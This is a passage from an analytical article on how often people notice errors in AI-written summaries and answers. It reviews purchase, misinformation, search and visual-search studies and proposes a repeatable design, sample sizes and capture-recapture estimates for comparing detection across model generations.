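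The paper's "32% more likely" to buy is a difference in percentage points. The effect is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But participants compared a full review with a short summary, and nobody seems to have read a faithful summary of the same review. Some of the difference could therefore come from the summary being shorter and tidier than the review.

The researchers measured what people would buy and pay but not whether they suspected the summary, so the detection rate is unknown. Suppose that readers who notice something wrong buy as often as readers of the original, 52% of the time. The 84% purchase rate among summary readers could then mean that a third of them noticed and everyone else bought (a third at 52% and two-thirds at 100% average 84%), or that nobody noticed and 84% bought. Some participants might also have distrusted the summary and said yes anyway, since no money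 was at stake.

The 32 points don't apply to review summaries in general, either. In the earlier version of the paper, each of the four models turned neutral or negative reviews positive in only about 4% of summaries. They turned positive reviews neutral more often, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. If summaries with an unchanged tone have no effect on sales, the wrongly positive ones would add about one purchase per 100 decisions, and the shifts in the other direction might cancel out that increase.

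One reviewer of the study objected that it had no human summaries for comparison, and that a change of emphasis can be reasonable editing. Alessa and colleagues answered that a review summary should keep the customer's judgement. That is a fair standard for a summary of one review, but the study doesn't show whether a person would have followed it more closely than the AI did.

### Where the 60% figure comes from

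Some press coverage combined the purchase result with a second number. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reported that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when users asked about the products or the reviews. The 60% figure is not about products, reviews or summaries.

It comes from a separate test in which models judged whether descriptions of political news were true. The researchers collected 2,801 real descriptions and made a negated version of each. The models had to answer from memory, but the events were too recent to appear in their training data.

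The final paper gives the rate as 60.33%, which exactly matches the average error of three small models on the real news items in the earlier version. Those models correctly accepted 75%, 35% and 9% of the real items, and correctly rejected 42%, 72% and 98% of the negated versions, so the third model labelled almost everything false. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. The 60% is therefore the error rate of small models guessing about events they have never read about, whereas a model that summarises a review has the review to work from.

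### Slightly false and grossly false answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an experiment from early 2024, Nahar, Seo and colleagues measured how well people recognise false statements without a source, although they used answers to questions instead of summaries. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 general questions: a true one, one with subtle fabrications and one with obvious fabrications. For one question, the true answer gave a colour as white, the subtly false answer said "pale violet", and the obviously false answer said neon green and called it a secret of the world's space agencies.

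Each of the 419 participants saw 18 questions, with six answers of each kind, and rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5. About half saw a warning beside each answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The researchers counted a false answer as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

| | True | Slightly false | Grossly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
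| Average rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Detected, no warning | | 25% | 48% |
| Detected, with warning | | 32% | 57% |

Without a warning, participants detected only a quarter of the slightly false answers. A person choosing ratings at random would detect 40%, because two of the five ratings counted as detection. Participants did worse than chance because they tended to believe these answers. They rated 72% of the true answers as accurate, so the false alarm rate was at most 28%, and probably lower because the rest includes answers they were unsure about.

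Asking participants about accuracy prompted them to look for errors. People reading an answer for another purpose would probably notice fewer. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants already knew the answers, so the results can't show how much detection depended on prior knowledge.

The warning raised detection without making people distrust true answers, because the false answers contained clues that the true ones lacked and more alert readers noticed more of them. With "helps patients", a warning could only make readers doubt faithful and unfaithful summaries alike, because the sentence is identical in both.

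Other research on warnings is less encouraging. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. For example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better in a study of three kinds of task. A note that summaries often drop words such as "may" and "some" might therefore help more than a general notice, but only if the reader then opened the source.

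Participants could also "like" an answer, and they liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of the slightly false ones and 34% of the grossly false ones. A model trained on such reactions would learn to avoid obvious fabrications much more strongly than subtle ones.

Nahar and colleagues expected newer models such as GPT-4 to be little more convincing than GPT-3.5, because an earlier study of fake news written by GPT-2 found diminishing gains in credibility as the model got larger. That study is weak evidence about models several generations later, and their own experiment tested only one model.

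### How often people open the source

Readers can in principle catch any unfaithful statement in a summary by opening the source, so it matters how often they open it. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier studies of chatbots and AI search engines found that people visit fewer sources when they use these tools. One exception is an eye-tracking study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which attracted attention but didn't change how often people clicked on results.

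Schott and colleagues tested a search engine for social scientists with and without a summary of the top five results. The 30 participants rarely expanded the summary, and they clicked on slightly fewer results when it was available. The difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. People who use an academic search engine are looking for sources to read, so they are probably among the least likely to read only the summary.

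Readers would have had good reason to check the summaries. Three of the researchers compared ten of GPT-4o mini's summaries with the titles, abstracts and other details the model had received. They judged five fully correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. Some summaries left out a result, and others included speculative connections to the search terms that the records did not support. Only two of ten Llama 4 Scout summaries were fully correct, and the model sometimes cited the wrong study number.

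Satisfaction with an AI tool is a poor sign that people have checked its output. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared search based on a language model with conventional search in two online experiments. Blanchard and colleagues report that participants choosing between cars found the AI tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

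How a system presents its answer can affect whether readers check it. According to the same review, people rely less on wrong answers that cite sources or contain noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations without sources increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, possibly because they make an answer feel complete. As models improve, noticeable inconsistencies should become rarer, and readers would lose one of the few clues they can use without opening a source.

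### Distrust, placement and reliance

Many people say they distrust AI, but this only partly predicts how much a summary influences them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms. The summaries moved people's attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the side the summary emphasised. A summary at the top of the page affected attitudes more than one in the middle, but it did not have a stronger effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

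Summaries about benefits clearly affected attitudes only among participants with at least moderate trust in AI. With summaries about harms, trust made no detectable difference to attitudes, but participants with more trust shifted their intentions and policy views further. Distrust may therefore protect readers from only some summaries. Familiarity with the topic also reduced the effect of benefit summaries on attitudes, which is consistent with prior knowledge helping people resist a one-sided account.

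*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that distinguished what people say they rely on from what changes their minds. The 278 participants considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read the description first, then Amazon's AI summary and some customer reviews, in either order. After each of the three, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it.

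Participants consistently called the reviews more helpful than the summaries. Yet the summaries sometimes influenced their ratings more, an effect the researchers call "unrecognized reliance". Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Summaries also had much more influence when participants read them before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Reviews can therefore still change the mind of someone who reads the summary first, but not of a shopper who reads only the summary.

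Wang and colleagues made some of their summaries by reversing the judgements in real Amazon summaries, which comes close to planting errors. A camera's fast autofocus became slow, for example, and its easy menus became clunky. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. But this doesn't show that they thought the summary was unfaithful, because the researchers asked for opinions of the product, not of the summary's accuracy. An Amazon summary also draws on many reviews, so a participant who saw only a few could reasonably suppose that the others were different.

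Blanchard and colleagues say that few studies have directly tested whether people doubt and check false AI answers in ordinary use. In one experiment they list, researchers inserted plausible false information into a model's responses while people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The review reports what people did, such as copying text and returning to the model's answer, but not what share of the false statements they noticed.

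## What a fair comparison across model generations needs

Most experiments with human readers measured detection once, for one model or group of models. Only the short-story study compared two generations, and Wen and colleagues compared a single model before and after training.

| Study | Readers | Source access | Errors | Reference labels | Unit counted | Detection rate | Generations compared |
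|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Contract labelers, singly | Full text, no time limit | Planted by people | The flaw's author | Intended flaw | 27% | No |
| Laban and colleagues, 2023 | Annotators, singly | Document, with changes marked | Planted by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Other annotators | Altered summary | At least 82% (balanced accuracy 90.9%) | No |
| Subbiah and colleagues, 2024 | Three freelancers, by vote | Full story | Natural | Three merged checks | Summary | 58% | Yes: 60%, then 57% |
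| Wen and colleagues, 2024 (task-specific reward) | Freelancers, singly | Full passage, three minutes | Natural | Known answers | Wrong answer | 59%, then 35% | One model before and after training |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024 | 419 participants, singly | None | Planted by GPT-3.5 | Known from planting | False answer | 25% if subtle, 48% if gross | No |
| Biro and colleagues, 2025 | 20 physicians, singly | Patient's message | Planted by researchers | Known from planting | Draft reply | 33% | No |
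| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Six physicians, singly | Simulated case record | Natural, one error | Researchers' audit | That error | 83% (5 of 6) | No |
| Alessa and colleagues, 2025 | 70 participants, singly | None | Natural changes of tone | GPT-4o-mini | Purchase decision | Not measured | No |

The figures from the first three studies, 27% in 2022, 90.9% in 2023 and 58% in 2024, aren't comparable because they measure different things. The 2022 figure is the share of hidden flaws that one reader named, the 2023 figure isn't a detection rate, and the 2024 figure is the share of flawed summaries that a vote of three readers flagged.

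Voting alone can greatly change the detection rate. If three labelers each had an independent 27% chance of finding a flaw, at least two of them would find it 18% of the time, and at least one would find it 61% of the time. A majority vote lowers detection whenever individuals miss more than half of the targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with images of blood cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven students missed even more.

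Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of reference labels. The experts in the short-story study had a balanced accuracy of 69% when scored against the first annotators' labels, compared with 67% for an automatic checker. Against the merged labels, whose rules favoured the experts, the same expert verdicts scored 86% and the checker 65%. To measure a trend, researchers therefore need to repeat the same procedure for each model generation.

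### A design that researchers could repeat

1. Choose documents that no model has seen, and keep them private so that later models don't see them in training. Have every generation summarise all of them under the same instructions and length limit. Companies withdraw old models, so save plenty of summaries while the models are still available.
2. Recruit readers from one pool and assign summaries to them at random, without naming the model. Give everyone the source and the same amount of time. No reader should get two summaries of the same document, because the first reading would help with the second.
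3. Ask readers to mark each sentence they object to and say why. Record every person's verdict separately, so that the same data can give a rate for one reader, for a vote or for a particular flaw.
4. Have other people and several automatic checkers search every summary for errors, one sentence at a time, under a fixed rule about outside knowledge. Grade each confirmed error for severity and type.
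5. In every round, have new readers from the pool check some of the old summaries again. Put those summaries through the latest reference checks as well.
6. Report error prevalence, the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the undetected error rate for each generation, and break detection down by severity and type.

Errors need to be graded because a change in their mix can change the overall detection rate even if readers are equally good at finding each kind. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports that proofreaders catch spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, which they can find only by relating several words or sentences. Detection rates also vary by error type for software. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers and had AI systems look for them. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 22% of one type of error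 and 80% of another. Almost every system also found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

Grading errors by severity shows whether the ones readers miss are important. Saunders and colleagues had labelers grade each criticism from minor to critical. With AI help, labelers made more criticisms, most of them minor, although the number of major and critical ones also rose.

The old summaries in step 5 show whether the readers have changed. Suppose readers catch 60% of an old model's errors in one round. Two years later, new readers catch 50% of those errors and 45% of a newer model's. Of the 15-point drop, ten points are due to the readers and five to the summaries. Changes of this size are realistic, since the unaided accuracy of Google DeepMind's raters rose by eight points between two rounds.

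Any one of the four rates can look good by accident. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the right share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancelled out.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Even careful reference checks will miss some errors, but researchers can estimate how many by comparing the errors found in two independent checks. Biologists estimate the size of wild animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

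Say the first check finds n1 flawed summaries, the second finds n2, and m of these are the same. The second check has then found a share m/n1 of the summaries that the first one found. If the checks are independent, it should also have found that share of all N flawed summaries, so n2/N = m/n1, and therefore

N = n1 × n2 / m

In the short-story study, the annotators flagged 35 summaries as flawed and the experts flagged 43, with 24 flagged by both groups. The estimated total is therefore 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63 flawed summaries. Together the two groups had found 54, so by this estimate they had both missed about nine. The GPT-4-aided annotators then found six more, which brought the number of flawed summaries in the merged labels to 60.

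The same calculation on the published counts for the other two pairs of checks gives estimates of 60 and 61. The close agreement is encouraging, but the counts are small, so the first estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 54 to 71 from chance alone.

The agreement also can't rule out errors that all three checks tend to miss. An error that is hard for one check to find is usually hard for another, and these shared blind spots make the estimate too low. The problem is worse for a model with subtler errors. In this invented example, each check finds 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and every flawed summary contains one error:

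| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 |
| Found by each check | 50 | 18 |
| Found by both checks | 39 | 13 |
| Found by at least one check | 61 | 23 |
| Estimated total | 65 | 25 |
| True total | 80 | 40 |

The formula recovers only a few of the missing errors. Its estimates also show errors falling by over 60%, when they actually fell by half. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing checks that work in very different ways, such as a person reading sentence by sentence and a program that looks up each name and number.

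Wrong flags, by contrast, raise the estimate. The experts had passed 11 of the summaries that the annotators flagged. If the experts were right about all 11, the annotators found only 24 flawed summaries, all of which the experts also found, and the estimate drops to 43. Someone therefore has to confirm the flags before using the formula. Counting individual errors is also better than counting summaries, because two checks may flag the same summary for different reasons.

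### How many summaries a study needs

Small studies can easily miss a real fall in detection. Take a fall from 60% to 45%, and a study that should have an 80% chance of finding it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If one person reads each flawed summary, the number of errors needed from each generation is

n = [1.96 × √(2d(1 − d)) + 0.84 × √(d1(1 − d1) + d2(1 − d2))]² / (d1 − d2)²

Here d1 is 0.60, d2 is 0.45 and d is their average, 0.525. The result is about 173 errors per generation.

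If 40% of a model's summaries are flawed and each has one error, collecting about 173 errors takes about 430 summaries. If only 10% are flawed, it takes about 1,730. At ten minutes each, reading those 1,730 would take about 290 hours, not counting the reference checks. To find a smaller drop in readers' detection rate, from 60% to 52%, a study would need about 600 errors per generation, or 6,000 summaries if 10% are flawed.

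The short-story study had 25 flawed summaries from the earlier models and 35 from the later ones. If the share that readers caught fell from 60% to 45%, a study of that size would have roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the change.

The 173 errors also have to be independent. Several errors in one summary, or in summaries of the same story, don't fully count as separate evidence. Researchers can have several people read each summary, but their verdicts will be correlated, because some errors are easier to notice than others. With five readers per summary and a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts, a study needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many readings of flawed summaries as it would with one reader per summary. It would need about 380 readings instead of 173, but only 76 flawed summaries. This is worthwhile if flawed summaries are scarce and readers are inexpensive to hire.

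After the reference checks, researchers could save time by giving readers only the flawed summaries and an equal number of faithful ones. But this could change how many errors readers catch, because half of the summaries would contain errors instead of a tenth.

### Why rare errors may be easier to miss

People in visual search experiments miss more targets, such as weapons in X-rayed bags, when targets are rare, just as the radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first study of this effect, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the prevalence of targets fell from 50% to 1%.

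Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more cautious about reporting them, by 1.8 standard deviations, but did not become reliably worse at telling them from other items. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases in most of the experiments and in more than 10% in only a few, so the results are weaker evidence about summaries from a model that makes errors in 20% or 40% of cases.

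Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use, shows how much this caution could lower detection in summaries. It assumes that a reader feels more or less suspicious of each summary and flags it when the suspicion passes a threshold. The reader's ability to tell flawed summaries from faithful ones is

z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A reader who catches 60% of flawed summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones has an ability of 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53. Now suppose errors become rarer and the reader raises the threshold until the false alarm rate is 5%. If ability stays at 1.53, the detection rate falls to about 46%. That is almost the whole drop in the sample-size example, although every error is as visible as before. If the errors had become subtler and the threshold had stayed the same, detection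 would have fallen while the false alarm rate remained at 10%. This is a strong reason to report false alarms.

Caution may not be the only cause of these misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses of rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often knew a target was there but responded too quickly, and caught the mistake if allowed to correct it. Someone who spends several minutes on a summary is less likely to respond too quickly, but could still lose concentration.

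No published experiment appears to have varied the share of flawed summaries and measured how many of them readers caught. The closest test on a text task is *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), in which participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This suggests that the effect extends beyond images, but recognising a malicious email is a different task from comparing a summary with its source.

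The effect is weaker without feedback, which readers of summaries seldom get, and it reverses in some classification tasks, as Caruso and colleagues note. As clear examples become rare in those tasks, people start to count borderline cases. Readers of a very accurate model's summaries might similarly start objecting to harmless paraphrases.

However, people who already expect errors to be rare may miss them even without feedback. In the experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed, the students who missed half of the cancerous cells received no feedback during the main part, but they had been told what share of the cells was cancerous. A reader who has heard that a new model rarely makes mistakes may be in a similar position.

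Rarity can also make an error stand out. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, a study of Danish readers, found that the kinds of error most common in students' writing were the ones readers noticed least. Readers may get used to errors they see often. But the kinds of error also differed in other ways, including whether the wrong form sounded like the right one, so the study is only weak evidence about rarity.

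A study could use two groups of readers to separate the effect of errors becoming rarer from the effect of errors becoming subtler. The first group would read a mix of summaries from an older and a newer model. If they caught a smaller share of the newer model's errors, rarity couldn't explain the difference, because they would see both models' errors in the same session. The second group would read only the newer model's summaries, at their natural error rate. If this group caught an even smaller share of the newer model's errors, rarity would be the likely reason.

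Readers could also estimate the probability that each summary contains an error, instead of answering yes or no. Researchers could then compare detection across generations at the same false alarm rate. In a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues found that asking for probabilities also reduced misses.

### Planting errors when natural ones are scarce

Researchers could have the newest model write hundreds of errors in minutes and plant them in summaries. They would know where each error was, so they wouldn't need to search for natural ones. But planting reduces the amount of reading only if errors are more common than in normal use. If one summary in ten contains a planted error, showing readers 173 errors still takes 1,730 summaries, and people have to read them all.

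Planted errors can also change how people look for natural ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. The researchers then added 50 displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and raised no more false alarms. (An earlier attempt using bursts of common targets did raise false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.)

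In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had students look for either a T or an O. When all the added displays contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. If summaries work the same way, a test full of swapped names would make readers better at noticing swapped names but not overstatements. That might help a hospital that wants its doctors to catch more errors of a known kind, but a study that used such a test to measure detection in normal use would overestimate how many of those errors people catch.

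Errors that a model makes by accident also differ from errors that it writes on request. If each model generation plants its own errors and readers catch fewer every time, newer models may just be getting better at hiding errors when asked to. That result would be weak evidence about how well readers catch accidental errors.

Researchers could ask the model to plant errors similar in type and severity to the natural ones that reference checks had found in its own summaries. They could then test whether readers catch the planted errors about as often as a smaller set of natural ones. If readers caught 60% of the planted overstatements but only 40% of equally serious natural ones, the planted errors would be too easy to detect. Even well-matched planted errors would leave out the kinds of error that reference checks can't find.

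A study could also get more errors by reusing natural ones. It could add flawed summaries from earlier rounds to new readers' work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. This would build up a stock of known natural errors for each generation, though it would take years. Planted errors would be most useful in the summaries that new readers check in every round, because those errors only need to stay the same between rounds.
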